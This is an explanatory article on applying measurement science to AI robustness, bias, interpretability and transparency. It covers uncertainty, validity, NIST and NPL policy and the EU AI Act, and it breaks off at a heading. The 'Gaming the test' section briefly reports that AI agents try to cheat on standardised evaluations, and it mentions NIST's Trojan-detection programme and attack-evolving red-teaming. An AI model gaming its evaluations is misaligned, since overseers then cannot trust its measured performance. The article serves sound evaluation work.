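# Metrology for AI: Measuring Robustness, Bias, Interpretability and Transparency

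## What it means to measure a property of an AI system

Metrology is the science of measurement. It covers units, measuring methods, the uncertainty of results and the comparison of results between laboratories. For physical quantities such as length and mass, it works so well that a buyer and a seller on different continents can weigh the same parcel and get the same answer. Metrology for AI is the attempt to measure the properties of AI systems with similar dependability, especially those that affect the harm a system may do.

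National metrology institutes do much of the physical work. Each country has one, which keeps the country's measurement standards and links its measurements to the International System of Units, as *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), explains. NPL is the British institute and dates from 1900. The US institute is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

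Four risk attributes, or properties that bear on harm, come up often. Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or because an adversary changed them. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people, which may or may not be unfair. Interpretability is how far people can understand why a system produced an output. Transparency is how far outsiders can learn what they need to know about a system, including how it was made and how it is used. Testers usually also report accuracy, the share of outputs that match the ground truth, meaning the answers that the testers take as correct.

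"Accuracy" and "bias" are awkward words here, because metrologists use both to describe the measuring instrument. A ruler is biased if it reads too long every time, whereas a hiring model is biased if it treats women's applications differently from men's. A test of the hiring model can also be biased in the ruler's sense, if it consistently overstates or understates that difference in treatment.

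### Weighing a kilogram

Suppose a laboratory wants to know the mass of a metal cylinder, so someone puts it on an electronic balance and reads the display. Most of what makes the reading trustworthy happens before then, and metrologists have a name for each part of it. The names come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. The VIM's entry for *measurement* lists three preconditions: a description of the quantity that suits the intended use, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system.

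The measurand is the quantity that the laboratory intends to measure, and it must be defined carefully. In one example from JCGM's *measurand* entry, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C. If the room is at 23 °C, the rod has a different length, and even an accurate ruler gives the wrong answer until someone corrects for the temperature. Measuring can also disturb the object, as when a voltmeter lowers the voltage of the battery under test.

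The measurement method is the whole procedure that produces the number. For a language model, that means the test data, prompts, settings, grading and analysis. A metric is the rule within this procedure that turns observations into a number, such as the share of correct answers. Two laboratories can therefore use the same metric but different methods.

The figure on the balance's display is an indication, and calibration turns it into a result. JCGM defines calibration in two steps. The laboratory first puts objects of known mass on the balance and records the reading for each. It then uses this relation between mass and reading to find the cylinder's mass from its reading. If a 1 kg reference weight reads 200 µg too high, the laboratory subtracts 200 µg from its readings for objects of about a kilogram.

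The mass of the reference weight is also uncertain. The first example in JCGM's *measurement standard* entry is a 1 kg standard with a standard uncertainty of 3 µg. Measurement uncertainty is the range of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. Under JCGM's *measurement uncertainty* entry, it includes systematic effects as well as random scatter, and laboratories often state it as a standard deviation. Uncertainties from independent sources are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the scatter of repeated weighings contributes 40 µg, the total is √(3² + 40²), or about 40.1 µg. Almost all of this comes from the scatter, so a steadier balance would improve the result far more than a better reference weight would.

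Traceability is the unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, that links a result to an agreed reference. For example, a reference weight is calibrated against a better weight, which has itself been calibrated. NIST maintains national reference standards in the United States and leaves other organisations to establish that their own results trace back to them. JCGM warns in its entry on *metrological traceability* that a traceable result can still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose.

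A hospital that measures the hormone cortisol in blood checks its method with solutions of cortisol in human serum that have certified values. These solutions are reference materials, which are objects with a known value for a property, used to check a measuring method. For AI, the equivalent would be a model or dataset with a known property. According to JCGM's *reference material* entry, a material without an assigned value can be used to check precision, but calibration requires one with an assigned value. The same would apply to AI: if ten laboratories ran a robustness test on identical copies of one model, they would learn whether their results agree, but they could tell whether the results are right only if the model's robustness were already known.

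### Two meanings of "standard"

The English word "standard" covers two things that French names separately, as JCGM points out. A *norme* is a documentary standard, a text in which a standards body specifies how to define, test or report something. An *étalon* is a measurement standard, a reference with a known value and a stated uncertainty, such as the 1 kg weight. Weighing the cylinder may involve both, since a text can prescribe how to clean the cylinder and how long to wait before reading the display, but only the weight provides a known mass.

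People who call for "AI standards" can mean documentary standards or measurement standards. A text that requires a company to test its hiring model for bias is a documentary standard. The company can comply fully by using a test that nobody has ever tried on a model of known bias, and its certificate will look the same as if the test had been checked that way.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the procedure transfers with little change. A tester can define the measurand, write down the method, repeat the test and put error bars on the score. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, and one of its conclusions was that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology. Metrologists are still revising their own vocabulary. In 2025 they debated whether to redefine measurement uncertainty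 as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 450 people answered a poll; two thirds favoured the new wording and half wanted more justification. The committee kept the old mathematical definition in its draft of the VIM's fourth edition.

Units pose a harder problem. JCGM's *quantity* entry defines a quantity as a property with a magnitude that can be expressed as a number and a reference, such as the kilogram for mass. An accuracy of 80% has no unit in the everyday sense, but metrologists accept counts and ratios as "quantities with the unit one". A gap of five percentage points between the loan approval rates of two groups is a quantity for the same reason. But there is no unit of bias. If one tester reports that five-point gap for one system and another reports twelve demeaning phrases per thousand outputs for a second system, no conversion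 factor relates the two figures, and neither tester can say which system has more bias.

Many AI scores also support weaker conclusions than their decimals suggest. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the classical list of scale types to AI. The types differ in how far one can alter the numbers without losing any of their meaning.

| Scale | Changes that preserve the meaning | AI example | What the numbers support |
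|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Type of architecture | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Rank on a leaderboard | Better or worse, but not by how much |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | A capability score from item response theory, which estimates ability from the pattern of answers | Comparing differences |
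| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Training time, energy use, number of parameters | "Twice as much" |

Averaging ordinal scores treats them as more than ordinal, and the resulting ranking can depend on which numbers are used to record the order. Suppose system A scores 1 and 9 on two tests and system B scores 4 and 5. A has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. But if the scores are only ordinal, their square roots are equally valid because they preserve the order, and with those B has the higher mean, about 2.12 against 2. An overall "safety score" made by averaging several ordinal ratings has this defect.

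ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition put to a vote from 21 April to 14 July 2026, still treats a property as a measurable quantity even if its values can only be put in order. A new chapter covers properties without an order, which are *examined* rather than measured. By that usage, a grader who sorts a chatbot's replies into refusals, warnings and direct answers is examining them, but the number of refusals is a quantity.

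It may not even be possible to rank systems by some attributes. If object a outweighs b and b outweighs c, then a outweighs c, and this regularity lets numbers represent weights. Perrier draws on the representational theory of measurement, which requires a scale f for capability to satisfy f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when system a is at least as capable as system b. If one model beats another at coding but loses to it at translation, there is no obvious way to rank them. There may then be no single scale of capability, only a scale for each task or some more complicated partial ranking. Nothing suggests that it would be easier to rank systems by bias or interpretability.

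AI systems change, but measurement assumes, as Perrier notes, that a property stays reasonably stable while someone measures it. A developer can retrain or replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so last month's score may describe a system that customers no longer use. A frozen copy of a model, by contrast, is an exact duplicate of the original and does not decay, so in this respect it would make a better reference material than most chemicals. Any report of a result therefore has to include the version and the date, and the result applies only to that version.

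### From a broad idea to a number

Specifying the measurand in the weighing example took some care, but nobody disputed what mass is, whereas people do dispute what bias and transparency are. Social scientists have faced this problem for decades with concepts such as democracy and ideology, which no instrument measures directly. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of their measurement schemes to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Researchers using the scheme start with a broad concept, narrow it to a precise definition, build an instrument to fit that definition, and use the instrument to obtain a measured value.

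Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The broad concept takes in every group and everything that anyone might understand by "demeaning". To get to a definition, a developer might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and then consult the research literature for observable signs. These turn out to be linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. If n₁ is the number of times the first pattern occurs in an output, n₂ the number for the second and so on up to pattern K, the amount of demeaning text in that output is

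D = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K

and the amount in a set of outputs is the sum of D over the set. All of this is still theory. The instrument comes next: people who count the patterns, the guidelines they work from, their training, and the procedure for adding up. Sociolinguists, members of the three groups and crowdworkers would each bring something different to the counting, at different prices. Finally the developer draws a sample of the chatbot's outputs and obtains a value, and the way of sampling determines how far the value generalises.

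According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument without defining the concept, so nobody can say exactly what the resulting number measures. Their example is a model that repeats pieces of its training data, which matters for privacy and copyright. The tester has to decide whether a piece must be at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words) or 50, whether a translation counts, and whether to include only what an adversary could extract efficiently. Each decision changes the result, and a tester who doesn't write a definition still makes these decisions in the code.

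Keeping the definition separate from the instrument also lets more people object to the definition. A person with a disability may have no use for an annotation pipeline but can read the list of patterns and point out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Metrology institutes are not well equipped for this part of the work. NPL thinks most of them are unlikely to have the necessary knowledge of AI's social side in house, and advises them to find partners.

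A laboratory calibrates its balance with a known kilogram, but there is no collection of texts whose amount of demeaning content everyone agrees on. Without such a reference, social scientists rely on indirect evidence. They ask whether the measurements look plausible to people who know the subject, whether they agree with other measurements of the same thing, and whether they differ from measurements of something else. A count of demeaning text that only tracked how negative the text sounded would fail the last test.

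### Reliability and validity

Social scientists group such evidence under two headings, reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. A "construct" is a concept that nobody can observe directly. Both terms reached AI research largely through work on fairness, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates them with systems that were in use.

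The scores given to Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience, illustrate the problem of reliability. A statistical model rated his effectiveness from changes in his pupils' test results, giving him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers do not change that much in a year, so the score probably reflected something other than teaching. This inference holds only if the thing measured stayed the same, and an AI system may not. If a chatbot scores 6 in March and 96 in April, the test may be unreliable, or the chatbot may have been thoroughly updated.

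Models that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care illustrate the problem of validity. The programmes are meant for people with the greatest care needs, but needs are hard to observe, so many of the models predict costs instead. Costs depend on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one model analysed by outside researchers, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Such a model may predict costs very well and give the same answer every time, so a reliability check would not have exposed the fault.

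Jacobs and Wallach express the difference with a person's height. If h is the true height, the nth measurement is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. With an ordinary ruler the errors scatter around zero, and the average of many measurements approaches h. With heights from dating profiles it does not, because both men and women add to their height, men more often and by more. Collecting another million profiles would give a very precise wrong answer. The same goes for AI tests, where adding questions narrows the error bars and does nothing about a flawed definition.

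Agreement between tests can also mislead. Tools that predict reoffending tend to agree if they all count arrests as crimes, and two AI benchmarks could likewise agree because they share a flawed assumption. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity still receives only limited attention in AI evaluation.

### Whether model behaviour is measurable at all

Perrier believes that a general theory of measurement for AI is worth building, and proposes building it in layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, where an electricity meter with a traceable calibration works as well as it does anywhere else. The next layers up are the system software, the model with its numerical weights, and the model's behaviour on tasks. The top layer covers what emerges in context, such as cooperation between several AI systems or alignment with human values. Each layer has its own observables.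 Some can be measured directly, such as power consumption or the value of a weight. A tester has to infer others from success rates or user ratings, much as a psychologist infers intelligence from test items.

The layers help to classify measurement methods, but they are less useful for the risk attributes, nearly all of which are measured indirectly and belong to the upper layers. Direct access to a model does not help much either, since one can read every weight to many decimal places without learning why the model refused a loan. Perrier leaves open which type of scale would suit which attribute and calls the question "a major theoretical challenge".

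In *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI*, Mari (2026) starts with a more sceptical question, whether anyone can measure the quality of a model's behaviour. Luca Mari works at the Università Cattolica in Italy and attends the JCGM for the International Electrotechnical Commission, so he approaches AI as a metrologist. He asks whether the measurand is well defined and the measuring system well designed, and finds that the answers depend on the kind of AI system.

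Mari's Class A contains traditional machine learning, such as spam filters and programs that read handwriting. The measurand is clear and correct labels exist, which he treats as the calibration standards. Problems can still arise, for instance when the training data do not represent the population, but he rates them as solved or well known. Class B contains systems that give a single answer to a single request, such as translators. People can disagree about what a good answer is. One common metric, BLEU, scores a translation by its closeness to a professional human one, but a good translation can differ from the professional one. Mari calls this class "partially solved, hard". Class C is conversation, where the quality of a reply depends on everything that came before it, and he calls it "unsolved, very hard".

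All three classes belong mainly to one layer of Perrier's stack, behaviour on tasks. If Mari is right, the main difficulty is getting people to agree on what counts as good, and sorting AI into layers does not address it. His own example of how testers cope with Class C illustrates this. The LMArena leaderboard has people compare the answers of two chatbots and turns their votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. In the usual form of Elo, a player rated d points above another should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Because differences in rating have a definite meaning, the ratings come closer to an interval scale than a plain ranking does, but the measurand is still whatever the voters preferred.

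Mari doubts that this can be fully fixed for chatbots, because developers train them partly on human judgements of their answers, and he considers that form of training "unavoidably ideological". He cites OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Such a document offers a partial solution, because a tester can count how often a model departs from it, which makes the measurand reasonably well defined. But the measurand is conformity with OpenAI's choices, so someone who rejects those choices has no reason to accept the number as a measure of quality.

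## The case for measurement standards, and the objections to it

A score based on OpenAI's choices means little to someone who rejects them, but a bank choosing between two credit-scoring models needs some score to go by. Suppose both vendors call their models robust. Vendor A reports that its model kept 95% of its accuracy when testers added random typing errors to loan applications. Vendor B reports 80%, but its testers knew how the model worked and edited the applications to get them approved. B's model faced a harder test and may well be more robust, but the bank can't tell from the two reports.

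The case for measurement standards begins with people who have to compare systems, including buyers, like the bank, and regulators. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for examiners evaluating how banks use AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. An examiner who visits two banks needs to treat them alike, even if they bought their systems from different companies. Developers also compare systems, mostly successive versions of a model, but they need a common standard less because an in-house test works well enough as long as they don't change it.

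To compare measurements across companies, people have to agree on a definition and then on a method. In the bank's case, they would first have to decide whether robustness covers typing errors, hostile edits or both. Even after agreeing on that measurand, two laboratories without a shared method could get different results from the same model by using different applications or allowing a different number of edits.

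Without both agreements, nobody can check a vendor's claim that its model is "robust" or "unbiased". Vendor A's claim is true of its own test, and results from a different test can't contradict it. A regulator then has nothing to enforce, and vendor B, which tested its model more severely, probably loses the sale.

### How NIST and NPL make the case

NIST made its case for measurement standards in *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a planning draft for a workshop. It wrote that organisations were putting AI to consequential uses, often without effectively measuring crucial properties, and that in several cases they had paid to deploy a system, then abandoned or paused it when problems appeared. NIST concluded that standards for measuring such properties were "critically needed". It planned to study metrics and methods, run evaluations, contribute to voluntary standards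 and build a community of people who do this work. For each property, it would specify what it was measuring, describe the metric and method, try the method on real systems and publish the results and data.

The best evidence in the draft that measurement standards for AI can work is NIST's record. NIST has tested AI since the late 1960s, when it began with automated fingerprint identification, and has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems. Most of them dealt with accuracy and robustness, but in face recognition NIST also measured how performance differs between demographic groups. Fingerprints and faces are favourable cases, though, because two images either come from the same person or they don't, so the tester has a ground truth. The record shows that a public institute can compare competing products on a narrow task, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots.

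NPL bases its case for measurement standards on confidence in AI. Stacie Hoffmann, who heads its data science and AI department, writes that organisations want to adopt AI but don't know how to evaluate it, which metrics to choose or who should be accountable. Her *Getting the Measure of AI* compares AI with aviation and pharmaceuticals, where metrology laid the foundations for safety. The comparison supports only part of the case, because aircraft makers rely on measurements of load, pressure and temperature, which already had units, while much of what people want to know about AI has none.

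NPL argues for involving a national metrology institute because it would be independent, although companies could in principle agree on shared methods among themselves. Such an institute doesn't sell AI, so it can work with rival companies without favouring any. It also belongs to an international network whose members already compare their measurements, which would help results from one country be accepted in another. NPL would leave the continuing certification of products to regulators and specialised bodies, and thinks competing with large technology companies would be unwise.

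The British government has accepted the argument, and on 29 January 2026 it announced a Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL, as part of its AI Assurance Innovation Fund. "Assurance" here means finding and reducing risks before they affect businesses or the public. NPL says the centre will do research and help companies develop and pilot assurance tools. NPL's chief executive, Peter Thompson, wants it to become "an independent national resource". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, expects it to speed up the adoption of AI and keep Britain in "pole position".

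Those two aims can conflict. An accurate test will sometimes show that a product is bad, which ought to slow its adoption. In 2021 NIST distinguished between a system that is trustworthy and one that users trust. Measurement standards support the case above only if they help users' trust match a system's trustworthiness, and a centre whose funders hope for more adoption must be willing to publish results that reduce trust. National ambitions raise a similar difficulty. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists among the aims of its Information Technology Laboratory both to transform how people measure trustworthiness and to "position the U.S. to dominate in the AI technical standards arena". A country may gain if the rest of the world adopts an AI test on which its companies do well, whereas it would gain nothing from having its own kilogram.

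### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires some of these properties. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Three of its articles are directly relevant to measurement.

Article 15 requires such a system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The Act sets no figure for an appropriate level and no method for checking whether a system reaches it. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations "such as metrology and benchmarking authorities". It names accuracy, robustness and "any other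 relevant performance metrics", so it covers bias, interpretability and transparency only if they count as performance.

The rules on bias are mainly in Article 10, which covers data. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to prohibited discrimination, and must take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. These requirements apply to the data, but a model trained on carefully examined data can still treat groups differently, and Article 10 sets no limit on how large the difference may be.

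Article 13 covers transparency and, in effect, interpretability. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and robustness, the circumstances that could affect either and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. An inspector can check whether the instructions contain these items. Whether a loan officer can interpret the output has to be tested empirically, and Article 13 doesn't prescribe a test.

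The Act as adopted applied these articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until supporting standards were available, but no later than December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The proposal supports the case for standards, at least indirectly, because companies can't show that they have met a legal demand for an appropriate level of robustness until someone works out how to measure robustness.

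### What American policy asks for

The United States has a voluntary counterpart in the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation works out what could go wrong with a system where it will be used, and under "measure", how serious those problems are.

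NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the online playbook that accompanies the framework, divides the function into concrete actions. An organisation chooses metrics for the most significant risks and records why it chose them and which others it rejected. It sets acceptable limits for the system's performance in advance. It brings in assessors who did not build the system, breaks results down by groups such as race, age and gender, and compares performance before and after deployment. If it won't or can't measure a characteristic, it has to document and justify the omission.

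The framework therefore recommends measuring all the characteristics and provides the beginnings of a shared definition, but it leaves the method open. Two banks can both follow the guidance carefully and still get results that can't be compared, because each chose its own metrics. A company can also follow the guidance without measuring interpretability, as long as it documents why.

| Attribute | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | NIST framework (2023), voluntary |
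|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Appropriate level; provider declares level and metrics | Part of "valid and reliable" |
| Robustness | Appropriate level; provider describes it in the instructions | Part of "valid and reliable" |
| Bias | Examination of data; measures against harmful bias | "Fair with harmful bias managed" |
| Interpretability | Users able to interpret the output | "Explainable and interpretable" |
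| Transparency | Instructions with prescribed contents | "Accountable and transparent" |

The Trump administration has since changed what it wants from NIST. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 contains more than 90 recommended actions, more than 25 of which name NIST. As quoted in NIST's March 2026 slides, the plan calls on NIST to support "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", publish guidelines for federal agencies to run their own evaluations, and bring together a consortium to find metrics that are "proven, scalable, and interoperable". NIST is also to build national security evaluations and measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. The stated purpose is close to the case for standards that NIST made in 2021.

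NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that the plan also tasked NIST with eliminating references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The effect on measurement depends on how broadly NIST interprets the order. The 2023 playbook recommends a "demographically diverse internal team", which plainly falls under the order. It also recommends breaking down error rates by race and gender, a statistical technique that NIST could keep without mentioning diversity or equity. If NIST dropped that recommendation too, American guidance would lose its most direct instruction for testing whether a system is biased.

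On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released for public comment a draft successor to the 2023 version, with the same four functions. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft also keeps the core attributes, the overall structure and the functions' 72 subcategories, and that organisations already using the 2023 version won't need to change much. The draft adds material on generative AI and agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the roles of different people in managing risk, and the use of risk management to obtain AI's benefits. Comments are open until 8 February 2027, so the wording may still change.

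The draft is called the *Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, or SI RMF 2.0. The new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The subject has not changed. The OCC's framework uses "SI" for the software banks use to detect fraud, whereas AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". The new abbreviation suits NIST less than most agencies, because metrologists have long used "SI" for the International System of Units.

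### Whether any metric can fit all of AI

NIST raised the most obvious difficulty in its 2021 draft. It did not believe it possible to develop a single meaningful metric or method for all of AI, and it did not expect to be able to deal with every application individually, "even with great labor". Part of the reason is that trustworthiness has several components, and the setting determines how much each one matters and sometimes how to measure it. A radiologist and a bank manager both want an accurate system, but a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between errors as different as a missed tumour and a wrongly refused loan.

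The case for standards survives this objection, because it requires only an agreed method for each comparison people have to make. Engineers measure the hardness of metals with several incompatible tests, among them Rockwell and Vickers, which press differently shaped points into the surface. Nobody has found a single true measure of hardness, but a buyer who orders steel of a given Vickers hardness can still check the delivery. NIST gave a similar answer in 2021, saying it would do basic research on measurement and develop evaluations for the applications that needed them most.

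Using a separate method for each attribute in each application requires a large number of methods. Five attributes in twenty applications already require a hundred, without accounting for different languages or countries. Somebody has to develop and maintain each one, and NPL notes that metrology institutes have neither the money nor the staff of a large technology company.

General-purpose models make the problem worse. A steel supplier often knows what a beam is for, but a chatbot developer sells one product to hospitals, schools and banks. A hospital therefore needs a test that fits its own use, and has to run it or pay for it. In its playbook, NIST describes current systems as brittle and poor at transferring to new settings, and concludes that organisations will have to rely on local evaluations and continuous monitoring.

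Evaluating models where they are used makes the results harder to compare. Hoffmann lists five principles from a meeting of experts held by NPL, including a shift from measuring models to measuring their effects in the real world. A hospital cares more about whether patients do better than about a benchmark score. But patients' results also depend on the staff, the equipment and how ill the patients were to begin with, so the same model can look good in one hospital and poor in another. A laboratory test with fixed data removes those differences, but it also leaves out much of what the hospital wants to know. Standards can help with both kinds of measurement, but a buyer needs to know which kind produced a given figure.

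### Gaming the test

A metric that people reward tends to become a worse metric, a regularity known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Part of the effect needs no dishonesty at all. Write a system's score as

S = Q + E

where Q is the quality that the test is meant to measure and E is everything else that moves the score, such as luck or a format that happens to suit the system. Measure all three as distances from the average system. If Q and E are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, a system with score S has on average a quality of

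S × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. When Q and E vary equally, a system that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. A buyer who always takes the top scorer is therefore buying some E along with the Q.

Developers make this worse when they work on E directly, for instance by training a model on questions that resemble the test. That raises the score but may not improve the quality being measured. AI systems can also raise their own scores, and NIST has published research on how AI agents try to cheat on standardised evaluations. Traditional metrology offers few precedents for this because the objects it measures, such as steel beams, don't try to get around the tests.

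NIST's 2021 draft suggested that one way to measure a property such as bias is to formulate it as a mathematical objective, which would also let developers train a machine learning system on it to "learn to be un-biased". This is excellent if the formula captures the property completely. But if it captures only part, training improves that part and the score, and the test can no longer reveal problems with the rest because it measures only what the developer has already optimised.

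One reply is that gaming is easier without a standard. Suppose a vendor runs ten equally reasonable robustness tests and advertises the best result. If the tests' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 4 points, the best result will overstate the model's robustness by about 6 points on average (the highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean). The vendor hasn't cheated on any single test, and outsiders can't detect the inflation because they never see the other nine results. An agreed method removes this source of inflation because the vendor can no longer choose which test to report.

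Testers can also protect an agreed method by keeping the test data secret. In a programme on Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training, NIST evaluates detection tools on data that the competing teams never see. Another defence is to run a new search for weaknesses on each model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, has built a system that evolves new attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break a model. Developers can't prepare for specific attacks that don't exist yet, though they can still prepare for the search method.

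However, a laboratory that wants to check a result needs the data, which secrecy prevents. NIST promised in the same 2021 draft to publish its results alongside curated datasets. It can do this and still keep test data secret only by splitting its material, publishing some so that others can study the method and hiding the rest so that the scores remain meaningful. Outsiders then have to trust whoever keeps the hidden part, which is perhaps the best argument for giving the job to a public institute that has no product to sell.

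### Settling too early

AI models change within months, but a standards body may take years to agree on a text. By then its members may have chosen a method for systems that people no longer use. Companies that have paid to comply will resist a replacement, and a law that refers to the old method may keep it in use long after researchers have abandoned it. NPL acknowledges much of this, writing that the thoroughness that makes metrology valuable also makes rapid development difficult, and that institutes like itself struggle with the pace of AI.

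NIST published the American framework in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and meant it to be a living document. The draft of version 2.0, which gives new attention to generative AI and agents, did not appear until almost four years later, and it keeps all 72 subcategories. Keeping them gives users useful continuity and was probably sensible, but it also shows how entrenched a first version can become, even when compliance is voluntary.

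NIST is trying to shorten the process with its "zero drafts" pilot, in which it writes a preliminary text with public input and gives it to a standards organisation as a starting point. By March 2026 NIST had published two outlines, one on testing and one on documentation of datasets and models, but not the full drafts. The pilot may save time at the start, but it does not reduce the time that standards organisations take afterwards.

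It is better to fix some parts of a standard for longer than others. A requirement to report the model version, data, settings and uncertainty will go out of date slowly because it applies to any test, whereas a particular set of hostile inputs may be out of date in a year. NIST takes this approach in its playbook, advising organisations to reassess their metrics regularly and develop new ones when the existing ones prove insufficient. Legislators can do the same by putting the duty in the law and the method in a text that is easier to revise, which is roughly what the AI Act does.

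Physical metrology also shows that a standard can change without making old measurements useless. Metrologists have defined the metre by a metal bar, then by the light of krypton atoms, and now by the speed of light. Each time, they made sure that the new metre agreed with the old one as closely as they could measure. AI testers could link an old test to a new one in a similar way, by running both on the same frozen models. If the two tests rank the models similarly, old results keep some of their meaning. Otherwise, the tests measure different things, and nobody should combine their scores into one series.

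Until an official method exists, buyers will use whatever leaderboard is popular, and that leaderboard can become just as entrenched as an official method without anyone having examined it. The objection is a good reason to be careful about writing specific tests into law, but a weak reason to delay work on definitions and reporting.

### Values inside the number

A figure looks neutral even when it depends on a contestable choice. A credit model might wrongly refuse 2% of creditworthy applicants overall. The rate could be 2% in every group, or it could be 1% among the 90% of these applicants who belong to the majority and 11% among the other 10%, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. Whoever reports only the average has decided, perhaps without noticing, that this difference doesn't matter. NIST recommends looking beyond averages for pockets of failure where the harm may be serious, but someone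 must still judge which harms count.

Combining attributes into an overall score requires more such judgements. Suppose model A scores 90 for robustness and 60 for fairness, and model B the reverse. If robustness has weight w and fairness has weight 1 − w, A scores 60 + 30w overall and B scores 90 − 30w, so A scores higher only if w is above one half. The test results cannot determine what w should be. In its 2023 framework, NIST calls for balancing trade-offs among the characteristics and observes that a designer may see them differently from the organisation that deploys the system. It does not prescribe weights, and it is unclear what authority it would have to do so.

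Politics also affects what gets measured. The Action Plan that directed NIST to remove references to diversity and misinformation also directed it to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Whatever the merits of either instruction, both came from elected politicians and their staff, and measuring carefully does not make the choice of subject any more neutral.

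Defenders of measurement can answer that vendors make this judgement whether or not they measure anything. A vendor that calls its model fair without giving a number has also chosen a definition of fairness, but has not disclosed it. A written definition and a list of rejected metrics, which the playbook recommends, let an applicant or a journalist see the choice and dispute it. This reply is convincing, but only if people read the documentation. A purchasing department that receives a single score on a certificate will probably not ask how the tester weighted it. A standard that requires separate results for each attribute and each affected group therefore does more good than one that allows a total score explained in an annex.

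Openness doesn't produce agreement either. Two people may understand the same definition of fairness and still disagree about whether a lender should use it. Metrologists can tell them how each model performs under each definition and how certain the results are, but legislators, courts and the public should decide which definition lenders use.

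## Accuracy: how a test score gets its uncertainty

Of all the properties of AI systems, accuracy is the one whose measurement is most like weighing a metal cylinder in a laboratory. Once people accept an answer key, they agree on what it means to get 800 of 1,000 questions right. Statisticians have long known how to calculate the uncertainty of such a proportion. Testers often skip that calculation, according to Keller, Steed and Bergman in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some results on benchmarks (shared question sets for comparing models) have no error bars, and many comparisons between models ignore uncertainty.

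### From answers to a standard error

Suppose a tester gives a language model 1,000 questions, marks each answer 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and counts 800 matches. The score is the average mark, 80%. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how widely such scores would scatter. For a proportion p from n independent questions it is

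SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the tester can report 80% plus or minus 2.5 points. Halving that margin would take 4,000 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score, together with the number of questions.

The margin of error covers only random variation in which questions were chosen and how the model answered. It doesn't cover errors in the answer key, for example, or show whether the model would still answer rephrased questions correctly.

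### Questions that come in groups

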